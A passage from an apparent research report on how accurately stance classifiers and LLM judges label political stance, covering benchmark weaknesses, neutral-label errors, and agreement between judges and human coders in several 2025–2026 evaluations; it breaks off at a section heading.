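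One way to test whether a stance classifier uses the target is to hide it. *Stanceformer* (2024) did this with BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, and the model's performance on SemEval fell by only 1.6%. Another test is to change the target and keep the text. *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet whose author believes in science and wears a mask to protect others. A classifier correctly labelled the tweet *favor* towards wearing a mask, but it also returned *favor* when the target was opposition to masks and when it was the unrelated "CD Disk".

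Benchmarks can hide this weakness because the stance of many texts is clear without the target. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) found this in replies to online rumours. Models that were given the target did unexpectedly badly on the replies whose stance could not be identified without it.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 1,500 examples to the training data in which one tweet has opposite stances towards two things, such as abortion and unborn children. A model can't label both correctly without using the target. The extra examples raised the model's F1 over all three labels from 41 to 69 on tweets about Donald Trump, who was not among the training targets.

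Those results come from small classifiers. A current language model receives the target as part of its instructions and is much less likely to ignore it, but its accuracy still depends on how the target is worded. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested several models on 2,584 Chinese conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a three-label F1 of 78.0 when the target was a noun phrase and 70.7 when it was a full claim. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.2 and 70.1. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions. Many evaluations of AI models use claims as targets, such as the propositions in the Political Compass Test.

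### Mistaking sentiment for stance

Positive words often accompany support, so a classifier can learn to treat tone as stance. Mohammad and colleagues had crowd workers also label the SemEval tweets for sentiment, and found that sentiment helps to predict stance but is not enough. One of their example tweets praises Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate, but the target is Donald Trump, so the right label is *against*. On tweets whose opinion was about something other than the target, their system did little better than always guessing the most common label.

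*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that language models also tended to label positive texts as supportive and negative ones as opposed. Warning them in the prompt that sentiment was a misleading cue did not remove the bias.

By 2026 the remaining cases were subtler. In StanceEval, opponents of a policy often wrote mock congratulations or sarcastic prayers of thanks. Albalawi and colleagues report that smaller models trained on sentiment routinely classified these as support. The strongest general models handled irony better when their instructions included an explanation of how people use it.

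### Losing accuracy on new targets

An evaluator who adds a new political issue needs a judge that can handle it without new training. Early classifiers did this badly. In *Cross-Target Stance Detection*, Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga (2024) compare the two parts of SemEval-2016. The best score was 67.8 on the five targets with labelled training tweets and 56.3 on Donald Trump, for whom the organisers supplied none.

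*X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) tests the same problem on a larger scale, using 67,000 comments by Swiss election candidates on more than 150 political questions. The comments come from Smartvote, the voter-matching website that Barmettler also used. Candidates answered each question with yes, rather yes, rather no or no before commenting, and these answers serve as the labels. The benchmark has no neutral class.

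Multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 76.6 on new comments about questions it had seen in training. Its score fell to 68.4 on new questions within familiar topics and 69.9 on new topics.

Vamvas and Sennrich also trained a version of the model without the questions. It scored 3.4 points lower than the full model on familiar questions, but only 0.6 points lower on new ones. Pairing comments with random questions cut the full model's score on new questions to 47.7, so it did use the questions. It had apparently learned how particular questions related to particular comments, and little of that carried over to new questions.

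General language models have changed this because they need no labelled examples of a target. StanceEval 2026 tested systems on women driving, which is related to a training target, women's empowerment. It also tested them on two unrelated targets, electric cars and a three-term Saudi school year. The best score was 94.0 on the unrelated pair and 89.9 on women driving. Albalawi and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison. About 70% of the school-year tweets were opposed, often bluntly, while the debate about women driving contained more sarcasm and conditional support. The difficulty of the topic may now matter more than its distance from the training data.

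Labelled examples from the topic being judged still help a great deal. *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (Alamr, Alqaeri and Aldahlawi, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 191 tweets about women driving. The model scored 71.6 without examples, 73.1 with nine labelled examples about other targets, and 81.8 with nine about women driving. A judge's accuracy on taxes or immigration is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a new issue.

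### Breaking under small edits

In *Stance Detection Benchmark* (2020), Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych combined ten datasets of tweets, news articles, debate posts and other texts. They tested a separate BERT-based model for each dataset and a single BERT-based model trained on related language tasks and then on all ten datasets. They then edited the test texts in three ways that should not change the stance: adding typing errors to two words in each input, inserting the phrase "false is not true" into every sentence, and translating the texts into German and back.

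| Test texts | Separate models | One model for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| Typing errors | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| Added negation | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Paraphrase | 60.1 | 63.8 |

The combined model was more accurate on the original texts but lost more accuracy after every edit. Schiller and colleagues suspect that it had learned more of the datasets' accidental patterns, such as a link between the word "not" and opposition. Typing errors cause mistakes for a different reason. BERT splits an unfamiliar spelling into fragments that no longer carry the word's meaning. In one example, the predicted stance of a comment that longer school days would be "so much easier for parents" changed from support to opposition after typos were added.

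The paraphrase result is less certain because only 63% of the paraphrases that Schiller and colleagues checked kept the original meaning. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from texts whose stance had changed.

Typing errors should matter much less for model evaluations today, since chatbots rarely make them and newer models handle them better. Other irrelevant features of a text can still affect its label. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found that language models wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana, and African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump. Party names can also affect the label.

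### Labels that mean different things

Two stance benchmarks can require different labels for the same text. Schiller and colleagues used ten datasets with between two and four labels each. One labels news articles as *agree*, *disagree*, *discuss* or *unrelated*, and another labels replies to rumours as *support*, *deny*, *query* or *comment*. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists datasets with third labels including *neutral*, *none*, *neither* and *observing*.

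*Neutral* can mean that the author takes a middle position, while *none* can mean that the text doesn't reveal the author's position. Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga prefer *none* for anything that is neither favourable nor opposed. But they also apply it to a text that calls climate change a hoax when the target is "societal impact of climate change", though many readers would label that text *against*.

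Reported opinions cause a similar conflict. SemEval workers were instructed to count a tweet as supportive if it only repeated someone else's favourable view, for example in a news story or a quotation. In StanceEval 2026, a news headline without a personal attitude belongs under *none*, so a system that follows one rule perfectly will make errors under the other.

The disagreement goes back to what "stance" means. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 28 distinct uses of the word in 19 studies from linguistics, philosophy and other fields. The paper distinguishes the position a message expresses in public from the attitude its author holds in private. A similar distinction applies when evaluations use labels of individual answers to describe a whole model's leaning.

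Classifiers transfer poorly between datasets, probably in part because the datasets define stance labels differently. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier only on SemEval tweets, it scored 68 on that benchmark but between 35 and 41 on four other test sets. Those test sets also had new targets and kinds of text, so the effect of the different label rules can't be isolated from this comparison.

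Learning a dataset's labeling conventions may also help small trained classifiers compete with much larger models. On VAST, a benchmark of English comments on many topics, Li and colleagues found that a small Qwen model trained on the dataset's own labels scored 79.9, compared with 78.1 for GPT-5.6, which was given only instructions. On the Chinese conversations, where all the test targets were new, GPT-5.6 led 73.6 to 60.9.

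### Benchmark texts in training data

Developers train language models on web text, which can include published benchmarks. *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL* (2024) points out that a high score may only reflect memorization if the benchmark's labelled tweets were in the model's training data.

*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) used stance detection as its case study. ChatGPT's performance improved after other researchers had published an evaluation of it on SemEval-2016 and P-Stance, a set of tweets about American politicians. Outsiders had no way to check whether the developer had trained later versions on the test questions those researchers had typed in, and general improvements to the model could also explain the gain.

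New benchmarks reduce this risk but can leak information in other ways. The StanceEval website published the percentage of tweets with each label, and Alamr and colleagues used those percentages to set how many tweets their system assigned to each one. An evaluator labelling new chatbot answers wouldn't have these percentages. The advantage was probably small, since their full system scored 91.8 on the two unrelated targets and GPT-5.5 scored 91.5 without the percentages.

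Leakage matters less when a judge labels newly generated answers, because nobody has labelled them before. But leakage makes a judge's score on an old benchmark poor evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Neutral posts in StanceEval 2026

Thirty teams entered StanceEval 2026, which shows how current models perform. The organisers ranked 21 teams on women driving and 13 on the two unrelated targets. The winning entry on women driving combined the votes of six language models, and its team used versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. The best baseline, Qwen 2.5 72B from 2024, scored 73.7 on women driving and 74.8 on the unrelated targets. The winners scored 16 and 19 points higher.

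Albalawi and colleagues report that the most widespread error was labelling neutral, factual or irrelevant posts as *favor* or *against*. News headlines, reports about regulations and rhetorical questions were typical cases. They based this conclusion on reading the systems' outputs and the teams' own analyses, and did not systematically count error types.

The organisers publish both the two-label and the three-label average F1, so readers can calculate F1 for *none* by subtracting twice the two-label average from three times the three-label average.

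| Team | Targets | Official score | F1 for *none* |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLShen (1st) | Women driving | 89.9 | 19.5 |
| ZHR (2nd) | Women driving | 89.6 | 26.7 |
| Thakaa (6th) | Women driving | 85.2 | 33.3 |
| ZHR (1st) | Cars and school year | 94.0 | 75.8 |
| JLShen (2nd) | Cars and school year | 93.6 | 73.0 |
| Thakaa (4th) | Cars and school year | 91.8 | 67.0 |

The team ranked seventh on the topic of women driving scored 84.3 overall but zero on tweets labeled *none*. There were only 34 such tweets, so these figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

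Some of it reflects the competition's official score, which gives no credit for a correct *none* and so gave teams a reason to guess *favor* or *against* when in doubt. Li and colleagues' test had no such incentive, because they averaged F1 over all three labels and simply gave each model the definitions. In the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 still had an F1 of only 58.7 for *neutral*, compared with 82.7 for *favor* and 79.5 for *against*. Only 35 of its roughly 655 errors confused support with opposition, and the other 95% involved the neutral label. These figures may understate what the model can do, because Li and colleagues had turned off its reasoning mode and sent it up to 100 texts at a time.

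Neutral texts can be the easiest to classify. On VAST, GPT-5.6 had a higher F1 on *neutral* (82.1) than on either side. Results depend heavily on which texts a benchmark counts as neutral. In *TTLab at StanceEval-2026*, Verma, Abusaleh and Mehler (2026) created extra examples for the neutral class, *none*, by pairing tweets with unrelated targets, but concluded that these may not resemble a real refusal to take sides. Their F1 for *none* was also unstable, with a standard deviation above 10 points in some configurations.

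Judges can also err in the opposite direction, by choosing *neutral* too often. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reviews an initial label and may change it. On a German COVID-19 dataset, the review corrected 25.5% of the labels and made 8.0% wrong. All of the net gain came from neutral texts, which made up 80.5% of the test set, while results for both *favor* and *against* got worse. On three other datasets, corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. The reviewer's general tendency to choose *neutral* happened to suit the German dataset.

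So a change of procedure can lead a judge to label either more or fewer texts as neutral. An evaluator who adds a second check may just replace one kind of error with another, with fewer neutral texts labeled partisan but more partisan texts labeled neutral.

### When three models agree on the wrong label

As a safeguard, evaluators often have several models label each text, then examine the texts on which the models disagree. Alamr and colleagues tested this on 1,400 tweets about women's empowerment, using Gemma 4 31B and two versions of GPT-5.6. When the three models disagreed, their combined label was wrong for 54 of 136 tweets (39.7%). When they agreed, it was wrong for 99 of 1,264 (7.8%).

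Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but unanimous votes were so much more common that they contained 99 of the 153 errors. An evaluator who sent only the split votes to human readers would miss all 99, so the check also needs to include a random sample of unanimous votes.

One of the split votes concerned a tweet that jokingly told someone not to fear consequences now that women were being empowered. Each model chose a different label, and the human label was *none*. The mocking tone is easy to notice, but it is harder to tell whether the author is mocking women's empowerment or something else.

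More detailed instructions do not always improve stance detection. Alamr and colleagues studied a set of tweets about women driving and wrote a 60-line rubric covering patterns such as sarcasm, reversed hashtags and religious phrases. They then tested it on tweets about the same subject from another dataset. Two models working together scored 87.7 with the long rubric and 89.2 with four lines of basic instructions. Each model used alone also scored lower with the long rubric. The experiment covers only one topic, but it suggests that a rubric refined on one dataset can be too specific to that dataset.

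Human labellers also had trouble telling neutral posts from those that take a stance. For the StanceEval test tweets, Alamr and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, of 0.48 for both women driving and electric cars, and 0.71 for the school year. The 0.48 scores are well below 0.667, the customary minimum for tentative conclusions. About 66% of the disagreements were between *none* and one of the other two labels, *favor* and *against*, although only about one tweet in eight was finally labelled *none*. Some of the systems' apparent errors on neutral posts may therefore be defensible readings.

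### From tweets to chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer usually names its subject, uses standard spelling and contains little sarcasm, so a judge has less to infer than with a tweet. The difficulties of judging tweets can return when an evaluation asks a model to write a social media post or imitate a particular person.

A tweet often makes one point, but an answer of several paragraphs may support a policy, criticise how a government carried it out and recommend an alternative. The judge then has to match each opinion to the right target and decide how much weight to give it. Benchmarks of short texts test the matching only in simple form and barely test the weighting.

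Reported opinions are also much more common in model answers. A balanced answer may consist almost entirely of what supporters and opponents believe. Each of those passages could count as evidence of a stance under the SemEval rule, while the whole answer would probably be labeled *none* under the StanceEval rule. Anyone writing a rubric for model answers has to specify which rule applies and how to label an answer that reports both sides but gives one of them the better arguments.

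X-Stance contains a few examples close to hedged answers. One candidate ticked a favourable answer when asked whether shops should be free to set their opening hours, but commented only that Sunday should remain a day of rest. Another supported negotiations to join the European Union but wrote that they were probably unrealistic in the next four years. Multilingual BERT gave the correct label a probability of 0.1% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. A person who couldn't see the ticked answer might also have been misled, because the comments contain only the reservation. Errors this extreme are unlikely with chatbot answers, which usually include the recommendation too, and with current models, which interpret text far better. But a judge could still give too much weight to a reservation.

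Errors about whether a text is neutral matter most, because developers often train chatbots to be neutral on political questions. Suppose a judge wrongly labels one in five neutral texts as *for* or *against*. In a set of tweets where 10% are neutral, this mislabels 2% of the set. If 70% of a chatbot's answers are neutral, the same error rate mislabels 14% of its answers and makes the chatbot look more opinionated than it is. A judge that labels too many answers *neutral* can hide a real lean.

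Most of these benchmarks also use only two or three labels, so they can't show whether a judge distinguishes full support from qualified support, or qualified support from balance. Five-point scales such as IssueBench's require both distinctions. The only way to test whether a judge makes them correctly is to compare its labels with human labels on the chatbot answers themselves.

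## How well judges match human labels on model answers

In at least six evaluations of political stance, researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels on some of the tested models' answers.

Two of the six studies appeared earlier in this report: IssueBench, by Röttger and colleagues, and the study of politically loaded terms by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, asked 11 models to respond to 89 political statements and trained a stance classifier to label the 88,110 responses. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had models reply to social media posts by politicians from 23 countries.

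The other two evaluations test whether models adjust their political answers to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a user's political profile, a user's opinion, or both. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations. In most of them, the user revealed a view on a topic such as abortion before asking the model about it.

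In the table, r is a correlation, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels.

| Study | Answers checked | Human coders | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people | Comparable with 0.80 and 0.667? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 500 | Two authors; a third settled disagreements | 97.2% (14 disagreements) | Macro F1 0.77 | Only the human figure, once converted to kappa |
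| Faulborn and colleagues | 264 | Two authors | Kappa 0.68 | Macro F1 0.93, after dropping low-confidence labels | Only the human figure |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 200 | Three members of the research team | r = 0.77; same side 75.9% | r = 0.85; same side 80.5% | No |
| Fu and colleagues | 100 | Three volunteers from the laboratory | Not given | r = 0.626 | No |
| Osman and colleagues | 35 replies and 35 quote posts | Two annotators, who saw the judge's label; a third settled disagreements | Not given | 31 of 35 and 28 of 35 correct | No |
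| Timoneda | 700 | One coder | None possible | Weighted kappa 0.71; r = 0.74 | Yes |

Only Timoneda corrects judge-human agreement for chance. His figure of 0.71 falls between Krippendorff's two limits, so it would support tentative conclusions. It is also lenient, because it weights disagreements by their squared size. On his 0-to-10 scale, a one-point difference counts a hundredth as much as a ten-point difference.

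### Exact labels in IssueBench

In IssueBench, two authors labelled 500 answers from a pilot study, giving each one of five stance labels or marking it as a refusal. They agreed on 97.2% of the answers. Chance agreement would be about 18.6%, based on the published share of each label, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.97, which is unusually high for political texts. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, three coders also used a five-point scale, but pairs of coders gave exactly the same label to only 54.5% of answers on average.

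Part of the difference probably comes from the rubrics and the texts. The IssueBench labels depend on whether an answer mentions the other side and how much, which a reader can look for in the text. In the pilot, 45.6% of the answers were completely one-sided, which makes them easy to label. The coders also co-wrote the study, so they may share an understanding of the rubric that outsiders would not get from reading it. In the other study, one coder agreed less with the other two, apparently because that person chose the neutral label for answers that hedged or declined to take a clear position.

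Röttger and colleagues tested 13 language models as judges, each with 8 sets of instructions. The best combination, Llama 3.1 70B with one of the prompts, reached a macro F1 of 0.77. F1 can't be converted into kappa exactly, but if the judge also agreed with about 77% of the human labels, its kappa would be about 0.72. Most of its errors confused fully one-sided answers with mostly one-sided ones, and it almost never mistook support for opposition. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side raised macro F1 to 0.88.

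The judge was chosen and scored on the same 500 answers, which makes its score somewhat too high. With a sample of this size, luck can move a macro F1 by about 2 points in either direction. If all 104 combinations were equally good and made unrelated errors, the best would score roughly 5 points too high. Real combinations differ in quality and make many of the same errors, so the inflation is probably smaller. Setting aside some of the labelled answers for a final test would have removed this inflation.

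Confusing "only" with "mostly" can change IssueBench's count of issues with a clear tendency, which requires the same label on at least half of the answers. If 60% of a model's answers on an issue are mostly favourable and the judge wrongly labels one in five of these as entirely favourable, 48% carry the "mostly" label and the model no longer counts as having a clear tendency on that issue. Merging the two favourable labels would avoid this problem and use the judge where it is most accurate.

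### Dropping the answers a judge finds hard

Faulborn and colleagues started with a classifier that Feng et al. had used to label answers to the Political Compass, but it performed poorly on the Faulborn team's hand-labelled test set. One author then labelled 1,320 responses as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated, and the team trained the classifier on them.

The classifier also returns a confidence value for each label. When the team kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, the trained classifier's macro F1 was 0.93, about double the untrained version's score, and it kept about five times as many answers. The improvement shows that a judge that worked in one study can fail in the next.

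However, the rule removed about a third of the data, roughly 29,000 responses, so the 0.93 figure describes the classifier only on answers that were easy for it to classify. The figure also measures agreement with labels that the two authors settled through discussion. When they labeled alone, their kappa was 0.68, barely above the 0.667 minimum for tentative conclusions.

Removing uncertain answers would do little harm if they resembled the rest. They probably don't, because an answer that hedges gives a classifier less reason to be confident. This matters for the result, since the team calculates a model's bias towards one side's statements as

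bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N are the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. Suppose a model agrees 40 times, disagrees 20 times and is neutral 40 times, which gives a bias of 0.20. If the confidence rule drops 25 neutral answers, 5 that agree and 3 that disagree, the bias becomes (35 − 17) / 67, or 0.27. The model now looks more partisan even though the classifier has labelled every remaining answer correctly.

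Timoneda filters answers differently, having two language models judge each one and excluding those on which they disagree, about 6% of the total. Claude took a position in 48 of the 139 remaining answers about abortion to strongly conservative users, or 35%. The experiment produced 150 such answers, so 11 are missing. The share would be 32% if Claude took a position in none of the 11, and 39% if it did in all of them. In either case, Claude took a position much more often with these users than with everyone else, whom it refused 97% of the time.

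The same calculation gives a much wider range when a third of the answers are missing. A share of 50% among the remaining answers could be anywhere from 33% to 67% in the full set. An evaluator who filters by confidence should report this range, or have people label a sample of the discarded answers.

### What a correlation leaves out

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the median label of three human coders with the median score of three LLM judges on a sample of 200 answers, 20 on each of ten topics. The two medians correlated at 0.85 and were within one point of each other on 95% of answers, but they fell in the same category (for, neutral or against) on only 80.5%.

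The people and the judges placed 39 of the 200 answers in different categories. Their ratings differed by more than one point on only 10 answers, so at least 29 of the 39 disagreements were about whether an answer was neutral or leaned slightly to one side. Most errors in the stance-detection benchmarks also involved this boundary.

The correlation between a judge's scores and human labels can be perfect even when the judge uses the scale differently from people. If people label four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1.0, but no score matches its label. The judge rates the answer that people consider mildly favourable as neutral, and the one they consider neutral as mildly opposed.

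It is tempting to compare the 0.85 between judges and people with the 0.77 between pairs of coders, and conclude that the judges agree with people better than people agree with each other. The comparison isn't fair, because the 0.85 is between two group medians, which contain less random error than one person's labels. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory estimates how reliable the average of several raters is:

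reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. The formula gives 0.91 for the three human coders. The three judges correlated at 0.79 with each other on the same answers, which gives 0.92. If both groups measured the same thing and differed only through random error, their averages should correlate at about √(0.91 × 0.92), or 0.91. The actual correlation is a little lower, at 0.85. This comparison is approximate because the study used medians rather than averages, but it suggests that the judges together measure nearly the same thing as the coders, with a small systematic difference.

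The correlation of 0.626 that Fu and colleagues report is harder to interpret because they don't say how well their three volunteers agreed. Random disagreement among the volunteers would lower the correlation even if the judges were perfect. But perfect judges would score as low as 0.626 only if two volunteers correlated at about 0.18, which is hardly any agreement, so the judges' errors probably explain some of the gap between 0.626 and 1. With 100 answers, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.49 to 0.73.

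Fu and colleagues deserve credit for choosing a difficult sample: all 100 answers came from the condition where their three LLM judges agreed least, in which the model received both the user's profile and opinion. The judges' rankings of how far the answers had shifted correlated at between 0.38 and 0.76 in that condition. When the model knew nothing about the user, their rankings of the answers correlated at 0.91 or more. A sample from all the conditions might have produced a higher correlation between the judges and the volunteers.

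The volunteers labelled answers from only one condition, but checking whether a judge's bias changes between conditions requires human labels from at least two. The study measures how far an answer moves when the model learns something about the user, and it assumes that the judge's bias is about the same in every condition. If a judge scores all answers 2 points too far to the left, the error disappears when one condition is subtracted from another, but a bias that occurs only when an answer echoes the user's language would remain.

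### Thirty-five answers and a visible label

Osman and colleagues had models respond to politicians' posts both with direct replies and with comments shared alongside the original post. Google's Gemma 3 27B labelled each response as support, oppose, neutral or uncertain. People then checked 35 replies and 35 comments, and found the label correct for 31 of the replies and 28 of the comments.

The second result is 80%, but with only 35 responses its 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 90%. At the lower end, more than a third of the labels would be wrong. The interval for the replies is 74% to 95%, so the sample is too small to show that the judge labels replies more accurately than comments. The evaluation reports its results by model and country, but the 35 cases came from seven models and ten countries, which leaves only five cases for each model and three or four for each country.

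The annotators also saw the judge's label and decided whether it was right. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but it makes people more likely to accept a label they would not have chosen. For example, an annotator might accept the judge's label of "neutral" for a reply that mildly supports a post, but might have chosen "support" without seeing that label. Agreement between the judge and independent coders is therefore probably lower than 80% to 89%.

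In the same study, the researchers also examined 30 posts for which a model had expressed different stances in multiple-choice answers, replies and comments. The judge mislabeled only three of the 60 replies and comments, but the researchers also recorded 22 cases of weak or indirect agreement or disagreement. Some of these might have counted as errors under a stricter rule, which may be why the error rate was lower than in the random sample.

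### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Comparing judges with each other is much cheaper than hiring people, and it often shows higher agreement. Timoneda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label nearly 28,000 answers. The judges first decided whether an answer took a position, refused, or stated one side as plain fact, then scored the stance of the answers that weren't refusals. They agreed on 93.9% of answers, with a kappa of 0.885, and their stance scores correlated at 0.923. The correlation between the judges and a human coder was 0.74.

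Squaring the correlations shows that the two judges' scores share about 85% of their variance with each other, but only about 55% with the human coder's scores. Some of this gap must come from random error by the coder, but with only one coder, we can't tell how much. If an evaluator reported only the agreement between judges, readers would not know about the gap.

The overall correlation may also hide poor agreement on particular topics. The conversations cover abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. There are also extra questions about gun control. Most models firmly accept climate science and condemn Nazism, so nearly all answers on those topics score close to 10 and are easy to tell apart from answers about abortion.

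A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two judges each give an average score of 9 on one topic and 3 on another, with a standard deviation of 1 within each topic. Even if their scores are uncorrelated within each topic, they correlate at 0.90 over both topics together. An evaluation that reports results by topic therefore needs agreement figures by topic too.

Both judges are among the six systems the study tests, so each one labelled its own answers. To check for bias towards their own answers, Timoneda recalculated the results using each judge alone. All the main results on refusals and on adapting to the user kept their direction and statistical significance. Three other results changed, and he doesn't treat them as findings. This is good evidence that the conclusions don't depend on which of the two judges he used, but the check can't reveal an error that both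 judges make.

Chalkidis took more care to choose judges that might differ. His three judges come from developers in China, France and the United States, and none of these companies made the models he tested. Their ordinal alpha was 0.91 on answers to templated prompts and 0.82 on answers to more natural prompts written by a language model. Both exceed 0.80, so the labels are reproducible by Krippendorff's standard, at least when language models do the labeling. The judges agreed least on the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro differed most from the other two.

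Those figures don't show whether people would label the answers the same way. The human annotators in this study labelled only the prompts, and their work shows why the distinction matters. Three people and three language models each ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained one real prompt, one made from a template and one written by a language model.

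The models' rankings agreed with each other far more than the people's did, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.65 compared with 0.21. But the models were less accurate at identifying the real prompt among prompts asking for an opinion. They ranked it first 25.7% of the time and the machine-written prompt first 58.6% of the time, while people ranked the real prompt first 41.7% of the time and the machine-written one 31.7%.

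This shows that several language models from different developers can be biased in the same way, in which case a high agreement score would be misleading. Ranking prompts is a different task from judging stance, so the result doesn't show that the stance labels are wrong.

If each answer has one correct label, two judges who disagree can't both be right, so their average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. In a study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, two of the judges chose the same category for only 39.7% of answers from three closed models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). They disagreed on the other 60.3%, so their average error rate on these answers was at least 30%.

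### Do judges do better when they compare two texts?

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is further to the right than to score each one, so comparisons might give evaluators more reliable results. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to provide strong evidence for this. It reports an alpha of 0.578 for judging texts one at a time and 0.86 for ranking them by comparing pairs.

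The texts are 23,228 arguments from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and others answer questions from an audience. Each of 22 language models scored every argument from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or marked it as not political. The researchers then tested these scores in two experiments with people.

In one task, 600 crowd workers labelled 1,000 arguments as political or not political, with three labels per argument, but did not place them on a left–right scale. In the other, 936 workers compared pairs drawn from 100 arguments that everyone had already agreed were political, and chose which was more left-wing or more right-wing, or whether they were equal. Because the 0.578 and the 0.86 come from different questions, comparing them can't show which format works better.

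The abstract presents 0.578 as agreement between people and models, but in the detailed results it is the agreement among the models on the 800 arguments for which they were most confident. The median agreement between a model and the people on those arguments was 0.424. Agreement among the people was lower, at 0.317.

The best model's 0.86 agreement with people was measured only on pairs where both the people and a group of 12 models gave clear answers. On all pairs, individual models scored between 0.52 and 0.80, and the best combination of models reached 0.81. An evaluator can't limit new texts to clear pairs in the same way, because that requires knowing how confidently people would have answered.

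Averaging accounts for much of the remaining difference. The researchers collected six human answers for each pair and used a statistical model called Bradley–Terry to combine all the comparisons into a single ranking. Rankings from the "more left-wing" and "more right-wing" questions agreed well, with an alpha of 0.889. But individual workers often disagreed. All three gave the same answer for only 27.9% of pairs when asked which argument was more left-wing, and for 22.5% when asked which was more right-wing. They were unanimous more often (48.5%) on whether an argument was political, though that question had only two possible answers instead of three.

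The study does support the more modest conclusion that scores models give to one text at a time put texts in much the same order as comparisons of pairs by many people. This is useful for ranking texts from left to right, but less useful for deciding whether an answer is neutral, because a ranking has no neutral point. If every answer moved 10 points to the left, the order would stay the same.

A fair test of the two formats would have one group of people score a set of arguments and a similar group compare the same arguments, then calculate agreement the same way for both.

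### From the checked answers to the whole evaluation

A judge's accuracy on one set of answers applies to another set only if the two are similar. The human check by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues covered only answers from open-weight models, which anyone can download. On all the answers from those models, two judges chose the same category between 70.2% and 78.1% of the time. On the closed models' answers, the range was 39.7% to 57.8%. People therefore checked the judges only on the group of answers where the judges agreed more often.

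The judges' disagreement affects some results much more than others. Loaded terms shifted every model's average position in the expected direction no matter which single judge the researchers used. But the share of cases in which a closed model changed sides was 0.6% with Command A as the judge and 11.3% with Llama 4 Scout. Human labels on a few hundred of these answers would help show which figure is more accurate.

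Accuracy on a single topic is also uncertain when people have checked only a few answers. If a judge matches the human labels on 16 of 20 answers about a topic, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. IssueBench has far fewer checked answers per issue, with 500 answers across 212 issues, or fewer than three each on average. Its human check therefore supports claims about the average over many issues far better than claims about any particular issue.

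Changing the judge or the rubric also makes an earlier check against human labels less informative. Chalkidis adapted the IssueBench instructions, changed the boundary between neutral and mostly one-sided answers, and replaced Llama 3.1 70B with three newer models. The 500 human labels follow the old boundary, so they can't be used to measure how accurately the new judges apply the new one. He had good reasons for changing the boundary, and the newer models are probably better judges.

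Most of the coders in these studies were authors, colleagues or members of the same laboratory. They probably understand the instructions well, but they may also have similar political views. If so, they could agree with each other and with the judge on what counts as balanced, while people with other views would disagree.

Many evaluations could use larger samples. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 labelled answers. Doing this for each of ten topics would take 2,500, which is more than any of the six studies checked, but a small team of coders could manage it. Doing it for each of IssueBench's 212 issues would take more than 50,000. An evaluator with that many issues would have to group similar ones or check only those that the most important claims depend on.

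## Experiments that change the text or the instructions but not the stance

Agreement figures compare a judge's labels with someone else's. Another way to test a judge is to change something that shouldn't affect a text's stance, such as the speaker's party, the order in which the judge reads two answers, or the scale in the rubric, and see whether the label changes. If it does, at least one of the two labels is wrong, even if nobody knows which. This test needs no human reference labels, and it can reveal an error that every judge and human coder makes.

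The evaluator also has to know how often the judge changes its label when the input stays the same. If adding a name changes 12% of the labels, but repeating the same question changes 5%, then only about 7 percentage points come from the name. The average score shifts only if most of the changes go in the same direction.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that labels everything *neutral* would always pass. So researchers also use texts whose stance they already know, or change the target to see whether the label changes when it should.

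### Adding a party name to the same statement

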